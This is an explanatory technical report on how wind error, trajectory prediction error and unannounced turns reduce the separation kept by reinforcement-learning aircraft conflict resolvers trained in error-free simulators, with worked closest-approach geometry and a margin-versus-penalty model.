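# How wind, trajectory prediction error and unknown intent affect learned aircraft conflict resolvers

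## How a learned conflict resolver is trained and what its simulator assumes

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least a fixed minimum distance apart. A learned conflict resolver is a neural network that does part of this job by choosing turns, speeds or flight levels for aircraft. It is trained by trial and error in a simulator, where in most cases every aircraft flies exactly as predicted and never turns unannounced. Real aircraft meet winds that the forecast missed, fly a little faster or slower than expected, and sometimes change course without warning. Researchers have studied how well the resolvers keep aircraft apart when such errors occur, and whether training with the errors, or giving the network information about them, restores any lost separation.

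### Conflicts and how controllers resolve them

The required minimum depends on the airspace. In the United States, *Section 5. Radar Separation*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires 5 nautical miles (NM, about 1.85 km each) en route below 60,000 feet, and 3 NM around many airports and in designated areas up to 23,000 feet. Aircraft can instead be separated by height. *SERA.8005 Operation of air traffic control service*, from the UK CAA, the British aviation regulator, sets a vertical minimum of 1,000 feet up to flight level 410 (roughly 41,000 feet) and 2,000 feet above it. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft are closer than the minimum. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation that there is still time to prevent.

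SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, an article in an online aviation safety library, gives an example of two aircraft on crossing paths. The first is 100 NM from the crossing point and flies at 400 knots, so it will get there in 15 minutes. If the second flew at the same speed, it would be 20 NM behind at that moment. But it flies 60 knots faster and gains a mile a minute, so it will be only 5 NM behind. The gap keeps shrinking after the first aircraft passes the crossing point, so the closest approach falls below 5 NM and the controller has to act. The calculation assumes that both aircraft hold their speeds for the full 15 minutes.

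SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* describes the usual ways to resolve a conflict, which are to change an aircraft's level, turn it off its track, send it direct to a later point on its route, or adjust its speed. Speed control disturbs a flight least but works slowly. A 20-knot difference takes 15 minutes to open a 5 NM gap, and the controller must keep checking that a change in wind has not closed it.

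Software already helps with the prediction. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the most advanced British tools, iFACTS and iTEC, which forecast each flight from a model of aircraft performance, compare the forecasts, and let a controller try out an instruction before giving it. Neither tool suggests an instruction, though according to SKYbrary some other systems can propose a turn. Researchers often compare learned resolvers with Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), a geometric rule that resolves conflicts automatically without training.

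### What the network receives, chooses and earns

Learned resolvers are trained with reinforcement learning. As described in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022), a program receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward). The policy is the function that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

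A speed-advisory agent is a good example because Carvell and colleagues single it out as one of the first of the current wave and borrowed some of its training settings. *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (Brittain and Wei, 2019) presented the first version, and *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) extended it to any number of neighbouring aircraft.

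Every aircraft in the sector runs a copy of the same network. The network takes in the separation minimum, along with the distance left to fly, speed, acceleration and route code of its own aircraft and of each neighbour. For each neighbour, it also takes in the distance between the two aircraft and how far each is from the point where their routes cross. Neighbours on unrelated routes or already past the crossing are excluded. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, condenses this list of varying length into a fixed set of numbers. Brittain and colleagues assume that all these figures are available, for instance because aircraft broadcast them. Since no aircraft may leave its route, the route code tells the network where a neighbour is going. The inputs do not include the wind or what a neighbour will do with its speed next.

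Every 12 seconds the network picks one of three actions: slow down, hold speed, or speed up. It cannot choose turns or level changes. Airliners cannot stop at a crossing as cars do, so they have to start adjusting their spacing well before they reach it.

The larger part of the reward depends on the distance *d*, in nautical miles, to the nearest other aircraft:

- −1 if *d* is below 3
- −α + δ·*d* if *d* is at least 3 and below 10
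- 0 if *d* is 10 or more

Any action other than "hold" also reduces the reward by 0.001, which discourages needless speed changes. With α = 0.1 and the 0.005 that Brittain and Wei gave for the slope δ in 2019, the middle line rises from −0.085 at 3 NM to −0.05 just short of 10 NM. Brittain and colleagues print a slope of 0.05 in the 2020 paper, but this is presumably a slip, because it would give an aircraft a reward of +0.05 for flying 3 NM from another one. They also call any distance under 3 NM a "conflict", although separation is already lost by then. The simulated sector is en route, but American controllers mostly use the 3 NM figure near airports.

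This reward depends on where aircraft are now. Carvell and colleagues, who train a network to turn two aircraft, instead penalise how close the pair would get if they received no further instructions. The penalty is largest when that distance is zero, and falls to about a third of its maximum at 5 NM and under 2% at 10 NM. This is closer to how controllers work, because they try to leave every pair safe even if the radio then fails. But it also makes the reward depend on a prediction, so prediction errors affect the reward.

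### One training loop

Brittain and colleagues run their aircraft in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek developed it as a free download so that researchers could compare results on a common tool (*BlueSky ATC Simulator Project*, 2016).

Each run of the simulator, called an episode, starts with one aircraft on each route. Others follow at random intervals of 3 to 6 minutes until 30 have entered. Every 12 seconds, each aircraft's network uses the aircraft's current state to assign a probability to each of the three actions, and the program samples one action from these probabilities. BlueSky then moves the traffic forward by 12 seconds and measures the distances between aircraft, and each aircraft receives its reward. When two aircraft come too close, only those two receive the penalty. The cycle repeats until the last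 aircraft has left the sector.

Training updates the network after every thirty such episodes, which run in parallel. Besides action probabilities, the network estimates the total reward to expect from each state. A discount factor of 0.99 per step makes a loss of separation ten minutes ahead count about 60% as much as one happening now. The update makes an action more likely in similar states if it turned out better than the estimate, and less likely if it turned out worse. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20% in one update, which limits the damage an unusual batch of episodes can do to the policy. All aircraft then receive the updated network and the next thirty episodes begin. Brittain and colleagues ran 100,000 episodes in 3 to 5 hours on one workstation.

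The test used 200 new episodes in each of three sector layouts, with learning switched off. In one layout an average of 29.99 out of 30 aircraft got through without a loss of separation, and in the other two all 30 did. With random speed choices, only 10 to 18 got through. The mean and spread for the imperfect layout are consistent with a single bad episode in which one pair came too close. These results are impressive, but 200 clean episodes cannot rule out a failure rate of one episode in a hundred, which would be far too high for aviation.

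### What the simulator leaves out

Brittain and colleagues describe their sector as stochastic and their agents as able to handle uncertainty. The randomness they put into the traffic is in the entry times, which forces the network to learn a strategy where it might otherwise memorise a sequence of moves. Groot, Leto and colleagues generate every scenario at random for the same reason in *BlueSky-Gym*, a set of ready-made training exercises for BlueSky, while *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) trains on repeats of one scenario with identical take-off times. But random entries only change how an episode starts. Once an aircraft is in the sector, the simulator's equations and the aircraft's own instructions determine what it does, and the same four simplifications keep recurring.

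The simulator usually has no wind. In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an aircraft with speed *v* and heading φ moves by *v* cos φ Δt along one axis and *v* sin φ Δt along the other in each time step Δt. These equations have no wind term, so the aircraft flies exactly along its heading. A simulator may also include wind that the resolver fully accounts for in its predictions, in which case the wind still adds no prediction error.

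The simulators treat speeds as exact. Brittain and colleagues simulate only Airbus A320s, and Carvell and colleagues only Boeing 757-300s, so type, load and airline habits never make an aircraft perform differently from its model.

Simulated aircraft also obey at once, with no delay for the controller to speak, the pilot to read back the instruction or the turn to begin. Very short decision intervals hide part of this difference from real operations, because the agents can correct errors almost immediately. The drones in *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) choose between a 15-degree turn and no turn every 2 seconds, and the agents in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) act every second. Carvell and colleagues note that British controllers see a new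 radar position every 6 seconds and try to give as few instructions as they can.

The other traffic either flies a preset course or runs the same policy as the learning aircraft. In BlueSky-Gym, one aircraft learns and the rest follow fixed logic. *Obstacle Avoidance for UAS in Continuous Action Space Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives its intruders a set origin and heading, and treats randomly moving intruders as a separate case. In the sector used by Brittain and colleagues, each aircraft has only encountered others running its own policy. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, relax this assumption for delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas, where two companies train separate policies and keep them secret from each other. The two policies learned to coexist safely, but they had trained in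 the same airspace, so each had long practice with the other, and every drone still broadcast its position and speed.

Researchers could build these errors into the simulator. In its review of earlier work, *Cluster & Disperse* (2025) mentions a non-learning optimisation model that allows for wind prediction errors, speed errors and delays in manoeuvring.

### Three sources of error

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) lists the aircraft's mass, the operator's procedures, the pilot's intent and the local atmosphere among the reasons real flights depart from their predicted paths. For a conflict resolver, it helps to group these into three sources.

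Wind error is the difference between the predicted wind and the wind the aircraft meets. It affects aircraft on different tracks differently, and SKYbrary notes that winds of 50 to 100 knots can make a Boeing 737 faster over the ground than an Airbus A380. Trajectory prediction error comes from the aircraft itself, which may cruise a few knots off the expected speed, climb more slowly than the model predicts because it is heavy, or start a turn late. Unknown intent means the aircraft makes a manoeuvre the resolver was not told about, such as a turn around a thunderstorm or a level-off at an unexpected height. According to SKYbrary, aircraft avoiding weather are hard for human controllers too, partly because their behaviour is less predictable.

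Faulty surveillance differs from the three errors above because a wrong, late or missing position report gives the network false information about the current traffic. With the other three, the network receives correct current positions, and only the future positions are uncertain. At the next decision it receives the true new positions, including any wind drift, and can respond if there is still room. Random position errors in an experiment represent faulty surveillance if the simulator changes only the reported position, and uncertainty about the future if it moves the aircraft itself.

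Pepper and colleagues argue that many learning methods trained on deterministic simulations fit the precise, noise-free trajectories and can then do poorly in real traffic. This is plausible, but they offer it as a reason for building a probabilistic simulator and do not measure the effect in that paper.

### Matched and crossed tests

In a matched test, researchers try a policy under the same kind and size of error as in training. Brittain and colleagues ran a matched test of 200 episodes, with exact flight in both training and testing. Training a policy in random winds and then testing it in winds from the same distribution is also a matched test. In a crossed test, researchers keep the policy fixed and expose it to errors that were absent from its training.

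Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy trained in calm air loses separation in one of every thousand flights in calm air, and that another policy, trained in wind, does so in two of every thousand flights in wind. We could conclude that a network can learn to cope with wind, but we wouldn't know how the calm-air policy would perform in wind. It might lose separation in two flights per thousand or in two hundred. Finding out requires testing that policy in wind without further training.

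Letting the network keep learning would invalidate the test. Brittain and colleagues trained a network on one layout, then continued training it on a mixture of all three. It reached the best possible score in 908 episodes, compared with 37,172 for a network trained from scratch. This measures how fast a policy adapts, but not how well it would perform on its first windy day. In another experiment, they kept the network fixed and sent between 10 and 100 aircraft through each layout, and the success rate hardly changed. But the arrivals were spaced the same way, and the aircraft flew as exactly, as in training.

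Wind can make the same traffic harder for any resolver, so even in a proper crossed test, a drop in separation does not by itself prove that error-free training caused it. The test also needs results from a policy trained with wind, and preferably from MVP, on the same windy episodes. If all the resolvers lose separation about equally often, the wind has made the task harder. If the policy trained with wind loses separation much less often, the calm-air training is at fault.

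## How wind, speed error and an unannounced turn change the distance between two aircraft

Simple vector arithmetic shows how much wind, speed error and an unannounced turn can each reduce the separation between two aircraft. The calculation doesn't involve a neural network, so the results apply to any resolver that plans on the wrong trajectory. The encounter below has an ownship (the aircraft the resolver controls) and an intruder (the other aircraft), both flying level at the same altitude.

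### Time to closest approach and miss distance

Let *p* be the intruder's position minus the ownship's, and *v* the intruder's velocity minus the ownship's. Each is a vector with an east part and a north part. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the gap between them after a time *t* is *p* + *v·t*. Its length is smallest at a time *T*, when it equals the miss distance *D*:

- *T* = −(*p* · *v*) / |*v*|²
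- *D* = |*v*ₑ*p*ₙ − *v*ₙ*p*ₑ| / |*v*|

Here *p* · *v* is the product of the east components plus the product of the north components, |*v*| is the relative speed, and the subscripts mark east and north. *Solution space path planning* (2026), which describes a planning tool for en route controllers, uses the same closest-approach calculation and flags a conflict when the resulting distance is below 5 NM.

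Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* that if *T* is negative, the closest approach is already past and a small *D* is harmless. They also note that without the outer absolute-value bars, *D* has a sign that shows on which side the intruder passes. They give the distance at any time *t* as the square root of |*v*|²(*t* − *T*)² + *D*².

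In the example, the ownship flies north and the intruder flies east, each at 450 knots. The ownship is 64.24 NM south of the point where their tracks cross, and the intruder is 55.76 NM west of it. With the east component first, *p* is (−55.76, 64.24) NM and *v* is (450, −450) knots. The relative speed is 636 knots, and the time to closest approach, *T*, is 8 minutes. The distance at closest approach, *D*, is 450 × (64.24 − 55.76) / 636, or 6 NM, which is 1 NM above the en route minimum.

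The intruder reaches the crossing point 68 seconds before the ownship, which is then 8.5 NM away from it. The distance between the aircraft keeps shrinking until the intruder is 4.2 NM past the crossing point and the ownship is 4.2 NM short of it. Half a minute before or after that, they are 8 NM apart. If the two starting distances are swapped, the intruder passes 6 NM behind the ownship instead of ahead.

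### An intruder that flies slower than predicted

If the intruder passes ahead but flies at 440 knots for the whole 8 minutes instead of the predicted 450, the relative velocity becomes (440, −450) and the miss distance falls to 5.05 NM. At 430 knots it falls to 4.07 NM. An error of about 10.5 knots, a little over 2% of the aircraft's speed, uses up the whole margin above 5 NM.

A quick estimate gives nearly the same numbers. An intruder flying 10 knots slower than predicted falls 1.33 NM behind schedule in 8 minutes. Only the part of this displacement at right angles to the relative velocity changes the miss distance. The rest changes the time of closest approach. If the aircraft fly at equal speeds, the fraction that affects the miss distance is the cosine of half the crossing angle. This is 71%, or 0.94 NM, for a right-angle crossing, 97% for tracks that cross at 30 degrees, and zero for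 aircraft meeting head-on.

It also matters whether the intruder flies faster or slower than predicted. An intruder flying 10 knots faster than predicted would pass 6.9 NM ahead, and one due to pass behind would gain distance by flying slower. Vela, Salaün and colleagues, in *A Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization Model for Air Traffic Conflict Resolution*, describe the same geometry using the ratio of the two ground speeds, where a conflict exists if the ratio lies between two critical values. In our example, separation is lost if the intruder's ground speed is between about 346 and 439 knots. A cruising airliner is unlikely to slow by 100 knots unexpectedly, so in practice only the upper limit matters.

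### A wind that is the same everywhere

If the forecast missed a 30-knot wind from the west and the intruder is due to pass 6 NM behind the ownship, the actual distance between them depends on how the aircraft steer.

If both aircraft hold their heading and airspeed, the wind carries them east together, and after 8 minutes each is 4 NM east of where the resolver expected it. The wind adds the same 30 knots to both velocities, so their relative velocity is unchanged and the miss distance is still 6 NM. In Hu and Prandini's model in *Aircraft Conflict Detection*, the uniform part of the wind likewise cancels before they calculate any conflict probability.

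Aircraft hold a heading mainly when a controller has assigned one. An airliner following its own route instead holds its track over the ground. *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight* (Paielli and Erzberger, 1996) explains that the flight management system continually corrects sideways drift but usually lets the ground speed vary with the wind, because using the throttle to hold it constant is inefficient in cruise.

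Both aircraft hold their tracks. The intruder has a direct tailwind, which raises its ground speed to 480 knots. The ownship has to point its nose 3.8 degrees left into the wind, which reduces its ground speed to 449 knots. The relative velocity becomes (480, −449) knots, and the miss distance drops from 6 NM to 3.2 NM. If the intruder had been due to pass ahead, the same wind would have increased the miss distance to 8.8 NM.

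This is consistent with *Probabilistic Aircraft Conflict Detection Considering Ensemble Weather Forecast*, in which Hernández, Valenzuela and Rivas show that the relative velocity of two track-holding aircraft depends on the crosswinds and not on the winds along their tracks. When tracks cross at right angles, the intruder's tailwind is the ownship's crosswind. The intruder's velocity relative to the air has not changed, but the ownship has turned slightly towards the intruder to stay on its own track. If the ownship held its heading in this wind and only the intruder held its track, the miss distance would still be 6 NM. So a resolver that assigns headings can change how much a wind error affects the miss distance, even when the assigned heading makes little difference to the route.

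The direction of the wind also matters. Portillo Perez, Fewings and Lei (2011), in *Flow management without en route capacity limitations by pre-tactical trajectory compatibility determination*, derive a formula for two aircraft that hold their tracks in the same wind:

spread of the miss distance = *T* × *a* × spread of the wind error

The spreads are standard deviations, and *a* depends on the geometry. For aircraft of equal speed, *a* is the sine of the crossing angle times the cosine of the angle between the wind error and the relative velocity. It peaks at 1 when the tracks cross at right angles and the wind blows along the relative velocity. In the example, this is a wind from the northwest, which slows the ownship and speeds up the intruder. At 30 knots, it cuts the miss distance from 6 NM to 2 NM. A wind from the southwest speeds up both aircraft equally, so the miss distance stays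 the same.

We can check the formula against a case worked by Hernández and colleagues, who used a different method. Their aircraft fly at 240 metres per second (467 knots) on tracks 45 degrees apart, and in still air would pass 5.4 NM from each other after 132 seconds. The north and east components of the wind are each equally likely to take any value up to 20 metres per second (39 knots) in either direction. The miss distance then has a standard deviation of 1,076 metres, and the probability of passing within 5 NM is 28%. The formula gives a standard deviation of 1,075 metres. It also shows that the wind has a limited effect here because it acts for only about two minutes.

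### Wind that changes with place, height and the age of the forecast

Real wind is not uniform, and the two aircraft in the example are 85 NM apart eight minutes before closest approach, so the forecast may be right for one and wrong for the other. When both hold their headings, only the difference between the two wind errors changes the miss distance. Suppose the intruder is due to pass ahead and meets a 20-knot headwind that the forecast missed, while the ownship's wind is as predicted. For the resolver, this is the same as an intruder flying 20 knots slower than predicted, and the miss distance is 4.07 NM.

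The difference in wind between two aircraft usually shrinks as they approach each other, because nearby aircraft fly through similar air. Hu and Prandini model this with a correlation *h* between the winds at the two aircraft, which decays with distance. The random disturbance to the relative position is proportional to √(2(1 − *h*)). At 6 NM apart, this relative disturbance is a third of the disturbance to a single aircraft if *h* falls off over about 100 NM. If *h* falls off over about 1 NM, it is 1.4 times the single-aircraft disturbance, because the two winds are effectively independent. The maps of conflict probability for these two decay rates differed enough that they concluded a method cannot generally ignore the correlation.

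A training simulator that gives each aircraft its own random wind exaggerates the relative error when aircraft are close. Using one uniform wind removes that error if they all hold their headings. *A Stochastic Hybrid Model for Air Traffic* instead draws a single random wind field for all the flights, with its variance and its correlation in space and time taken from public weather data.

Paielli and Erzberger note that errors grow faster in climb and descent than in cruise. A climbing aircraft passes through layers with different winds, so its position error depends roughly on the average wind error along the way. If the intruder's unpredicted headwind rose steadily from 0 to 20 knots during the 8 minutes, the intruder would be 1.33 NM late and the miss distance would be about 5.0 NM, compared with 4.07 NM if the headwind had been 20 knots throughout.

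According to Portillo Perez and colleagues, the typical wind error also grows with the age of the forecast, by about 1.5 metres per second (3 knots) between a one-hour and a six-hour forecast. They use 6 metres per second for a six-hour forecast. In the worst geometry, a typical error of that size lasting 8 minutes gives the miss distance a standard deviation of 1.6 NM.

Weather centres also publish ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. The more the forecasts disagree, the greater the uncertainty. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Methodology for Aircraft Conflict Detection Under Wind Uncertainty*, de la Mota, Cerezo-Magaña and colleagues (2024) applied 300 forecasts per date to three simulated aircraft, with wind that varied from place to place. They used the same starting positions with the weather of two consecutive mornings. On the first morning,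 the method predicted conflicts between all three pairs. On the second, one pair passed the usual test for being clear of conflict, which requires the mean distance minus two standard deviations to stay above 5 NM. A fuller calculation still gave that pair a 2.6% chance of being too close at its nearest point, about 22 minutes ahead.

Simply counting the forecasts in which that pair came too close gave 2 out of 300, or 0.7%. De la Mota and colleagues consider the higher figure more accurate because it also uses the near misses. That is reasonable, but they had no outside check, and two cases are too few to show which figure is more accurate.

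### An intruder that turns without warning

A turn changes the relative velocity far more than a few knots of speed or wind. Suppose the intruder is again due to pass 6 NM ahead. Three minutes before closest approach, it turns 30 degrees to the right, towards the ownship. Its velocity becomes (390, −225) knots and the relative velocity becomes (390, −675) knots. The two aircraft then pass 2.4 NM apart, about 2.5 minutes after the turn.

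The sign of *D* has also changed, because the 30-degree turn makes the intruder pass behind the ownship instead of in front of it. A 21-degree turn would have put the two aircraft on a collision course. A 30-degree turn to the left would have increased the miss distance to 14 NM.

These figures assume an instantaneous turn. At a 25-degree bank angle, an aircraft at this speed needs about 26 seconds to turn 30 degrees, and the miss distance would be closer to 1.8 NM. A slower turn reduces the miss distance in this geometry because the intruder does not get as far behind the ownship.

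A resolver that extends current velocities in a straight line cannot predict a conflict caused by an unannounced turn until the turn begins. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, name this as the main limitation of such state-based prediction. The advantage of state-based prediction is that it needs no flight plan and still works when an aircraft departs from one. They suggest also checking the velocity an aircraft intends to fly next, and a rule that no aircraft may turn into a conflict. Both depend on the aircraft knowing and sharing its plan, or at least checking it before acting, and an intruder swerving around a thunderstorm may do neither.

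Rahman and colleagues also give a formula for the time when separation is first lost, *T* − √(*R*² − *D*²) / |*v*|, where *R* is the required minimum separation. For the instantaneous turn, the aircraft come within 5 NM after 2 minutes and 9 seconds. In that time, a controller would have to notice the turn, choose an instruction and give it, and the pilot would have to carry it out.

### How the errors grow with look-ahead time

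The look-ahead time is how long before closest approach the resolver makes its prediction. The table repeats the worked case for different look-ahead times. The error lasts from the prediction until closest approach, and the planned miss distance is always 6 NM. The intruder is due to pass ahead in the two speed columns and behind in the two wind columns, and both aircraft hold their tracks in the wind.

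| Look-ahead time (minutes) | Intruder 10 knots slow | Intruder 20 knots slow | 30-knot wind from the west | 30-knot wind from the northwest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.76 NM | 5.52 NM | 5.29 NM | 4.99 NM |
| 4 | 5.52 NM | 5.03 NM | 4.58 NM | 3.99 NM |
| 8 | 5.05 NM | 4.07 NM | 3.17 NM | 1.99 NM |
| 12 | 4.57 NM | 3.11 NM | 1.75 NM | 0.01 NM |
| 20 | 3.62 NM | 1.18 NM | 1.08 NM, ahead | 4.01 NM, ahead |

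Each column changes at a constant rate, 0.12 NM per minute for a 10-knot speed error and 0.50 NM per minute for the worst wind. At 20 minutes both winds have moved the intruder from one side of the ownship to the other.

A 30-degree turn changes the miss distance by 2.7 NM for every minute left before closest approach, 23 times as fast as the 10-knot speed error does. An intruder that turns one minute before closest approach still passes 3.1 NM ahead, and one that turns two minutes before passes only 0.3 NM ahead. One that turns four minutes before passes 5.2 NM behind, so the aircraft keep the required separation. An earlier turn is therefore not always more dangerous, although a different turn angle would shift these times.

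Position error grows in proportion to time only if the wind or speed error causing it persists. Vela and colleagues justify this assumption for wind on the grounds that errors close together in time are strongly correlated, so a headwind that the forecast misses now will probably still be there in a few minutes. Hu and Prandini instead treat the random part of the wind as independent from one moment to the next, so its effects partly cancel and the spread in position grows with the square root of time. If both models gave a spread of 0.25 NM after one minute, then after 16 minutes the first would give 4 NM and the second only 1 NM. Training simulators that draw a new random wind at every step follow the second pattern, which probably makes them too easy at long look-ahead times.

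Paielli and Erzberger calculate probabilities from the steady growth in prediction error. They take 0.25 NM per minute as the typical growth in error along the track in cruise, add a constant sideways error of 1 NM, and assume that both errors follow a normal distribution. Their formula gives a 24% chance that the aircraft in our 6 NM crossing come within 5 NM of each other when the prediction is 4 minutes old, 33% at 8 minutes and 41% at 20 minutes. A million random trials for each of 72 geometries agreed with the formula to within 1.8 percentage points. Paielli and Erzberger did not model correlation between the two aircraft's wind errors, which they expect to matter most at small crossing angles.

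Long look-ahead times also make real conflicts harder to recognise. By the same formula, two aircraft on an exact collision course have a 97% chance of losing separation when they are 8 minutes away, but 67% at 20 minutes. For a pair planned to pass 10 NM apart, the chance rises from 1% at 8 minutes to 16% at 20 minutes. So a resolver that acts early will sometimes move aircraft that would have passed safely, but waiting will require sharper manoeuvres.

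Portillo Perez and colleagues recommend planning trajectories 10 to 12 NM apart an hour in advance. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, which gives a standard deviation of 11.7 NM for a right-angle crossing when a speed error of 6 metres per second lasts an hour.

### How new position reports limit the growth

The error starts growing again from zero with each new position report. The reported ground velocity already includes the current wind, so a steady wind causes no error in state-based prediction as long as no aircraft turns. Once the resolver turns an aircraft, the wind does cause an error, because the new ground speed depends on it. In the 30-knot wind from the west, an aircraft turning from north to east would gain about 30 knots of ground speed.

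An error in an aircraft's reported position shifts the predicted miss distance by a roughly fixed amount, while the effect of an error in its reported velocity grows with look-ahead time. In simulated drone encounters with both errors, Rahman and colleagues found that the chance of detecting a conflict was below 50% when the loss of separation was exactly at the look-ahead limit. The resolver checked repeatedly, so it had more chances to detect the conflict as the drones came closer.

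Consiglio, Hoadley and Allen (2009), in *Estimation of Separation Buffers for Wind-Prediction Error in an Airborne Separation Assistance*, show that replanning can limit the separation lost to wind-prediction error. They simulated aircraft crossing a circle 160 NM wide at random angles, all at one level. Every aircraft carried a conventional, non-learning planner that looked 10 minutes ahead and aimed for 5 NM of separation with no added buffer. The planners assumed no wind, but the true wind was up to 40 knots, which can shift the miss distance by 6.7 NM over 10 minutes. At densities of 5 and 10 aircraft per 10,000 square NM, the curve fitted to the worst miss distances fell only from just over 5 NM without wind to about 3.4 NM at 40 knots. A 40-knot wind produces that 1.6 NM loss in about two and a half minutes, which is consistent with the planner being able to change the route until two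 minutes before a loss of separation.

Consiglio and colleagues also conclude that, at the traffic density of the time, aircraft would need no extra distance between them for wind errors up to 40 knots. This is an extrapolation, because the lowest density they simulated was 3.5 times as high.

Replanning helps less against the unannounced turn because little time is left. If the ownship reacts the moment the intruder turns, a right turn of about 9 degrees restores 5 NM of separation. If it reacts one minute later, it needs about 15 degrees, and after 2 minutes and 9 seconds the aircraft are already less than 5 NM apart. A learned policy that decides every few seconds can react almost at once, but the size of the turn it needs also depends on how much margin it learned to keep.

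## Why a policy trained without errors keeps too little margin

How far apart a trained policy keeps aircraft depends on what was rewarded during training. To gain margin, the planned miss distance beyond the required minimum, aircraft must turn further or change speed by more. In a simulator where every prediction comes true, these larger maneuvers bring no benefit.

### What the reward makes worthwhile

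Rewards for conflict resolvers usually combine a large penalty for losing separation with small penalties for manoeuvring. Brittain and Wei started in 2019 with a reward that depended only on distance. Brittain and colleagues added the 0.001 penalty for speed changes and advise keeping it much smaller than the distance penalty. *AAM-Gym* (2022), a test bed for air taxis and similar aircraft, uses the same value. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) also penalises altitude changes and time spent in the air, so that aircraft don't simply slow down.

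When there are no errors and the only penalties are for losing separation and for deviating, the best policy flies just outside the separation limit. A planned miss distance of 5.01 NM avoids the large penalty for losing separation just as well as 6 NM does, with a smaller manoeuvre. Making that penalty a thousand times larger doesn't change the best policy, because 5.01 NM already avoids it.

The sloping part of the reward in Brittain and colleagues' system partly offsets this problem. With the 2019 slope, one extra nautical mile of separation for a single 12-second step is worth as much as avoiding five speed changes, so aircraft trained with it probably stay some way beyond 3 NM. But the designer chose that slope by hand, and it gives the same incentive whether the wind forecast is perfect or wrong by 40 knots.

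### A model with one decision

A small model shows how much margin an error makes worthwhile. The resolver decides once, for one pair of aircraft, and chooses a margin *b* of zero or more. Each nautical mile of margin costs 1 and a loss of separation costs *P* = 10. The actual miss distance differs from the planned one by a random error, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The expected cost is

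cost = *b* + *P* × (probability that the error uses up more than *b*)

A little more margin raises the first term and lowers the second. The best margin is where the two changes are equal:

(*P*/*s*) × φ(*b*/*s*) = 1

Here φ is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve. For *s* = 1 NM, φ(*b*) must equal 0.1, which gives a margin of 1.66 NM. The error still exceeds that margin in 4.8% of encounters. The table gives the results for a larger error and a larger penalty.

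| Penalty *P* | Error in training (*s*) | Best margin | Losses when *s* = 1 NM | Losses when *s* = 2 NM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0 NM | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 NM | 1.66 NM | 4.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 2 NM | 2.35 NM | 0.9% | 12% |
| 100 | none | 0 NM | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 1 NM | 2.72 NM | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 2 NM | 4.89 NM | below 0.001% | 0.7% |

The policy trained without errors never loses separation in its own simulator, but it loses separation in half of all encounters once there is any error, since the error is as likely to shrink the distance as to widen it. Training with the right error greatly reduces these losses, but the policy then keeps extra margin in every encounter, including those that would have been safe without it. Reducing losses further takes more margin. At *s* = 1 NM, cutting losses to 1% takes 2.33 NM of margin, 0.1% takes 3.09 NM and 0.01% takes 3.72 NM. These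 margins double if the error doubles.

Training with an error of 1 NM protects poorly against an error of 2 NM. With a penalty of 10, the policy trained at 1 NM loses separation in 20% of encounters at 2 NM, and retraining at 2 NM reduces this to 12%. The expected cost falls only from 3.69 to 3.55, so someone comparing only total reward could miss the two-fifths drop in losses of separation. With a penalty of 100, retraining reduces these losses twelvefold.

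Very large training errors reduce the margin instead. With a penalty of 10, the best margin peaks at 2.42 NM when *s* is also 2.42 NM, and falls to zero when *s* reaches about 4 NM, because each extra mile of margin then prevents too few losses to justify adding it. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe something similar in ACAS X, the successor to the collision warning system that airliners carry. In a simplified version of its logic, the best choice in some situations just before a collision is to give no advice, because neither a climb nor a descent would help.

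### How the assumed error shapes behaviour

ACAS X chooses its advice from a table that engineers compute in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave. In an early version of this approach, *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer set the penalty at 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert. Earlier work had assumed that pilots always respond in the same way, but their model gives the pilot a 1 in 6 chance of responding in each second, an average delay of five seconds. They report that this made the system significantly more robust.

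They also compared two assumptions about a pilot whose instructions change from "descend" to "climb". In one, the pilot obeys the new instruction with probability 1/4 and otherwise ignores all instructions. In the other, a pilot who doesn't obey keeps descending. Under the second assumption, the best policy reverses a descent in more situations, to leave time for a slow response. It also tells the pilot to descend faster in some situations where the best policy under the first assumption does not. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raises the concern that an inaccurate model of aircraft behaviour could leave weaknesses in the finished system.

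A learned policy for delivery drones shows the same dependence. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) took a policy trained with exact positions and corrupted its satellite positions and speeds so that danger looked further away. Without retraining the policy, they added margin through its input, using a filter that moves the reported positions of each pair of aircraft towards each other before they reach the policy. The filter deals with faulty surveillance rather than an uncertain future, but it needs an assumed error size, as the margin model does.

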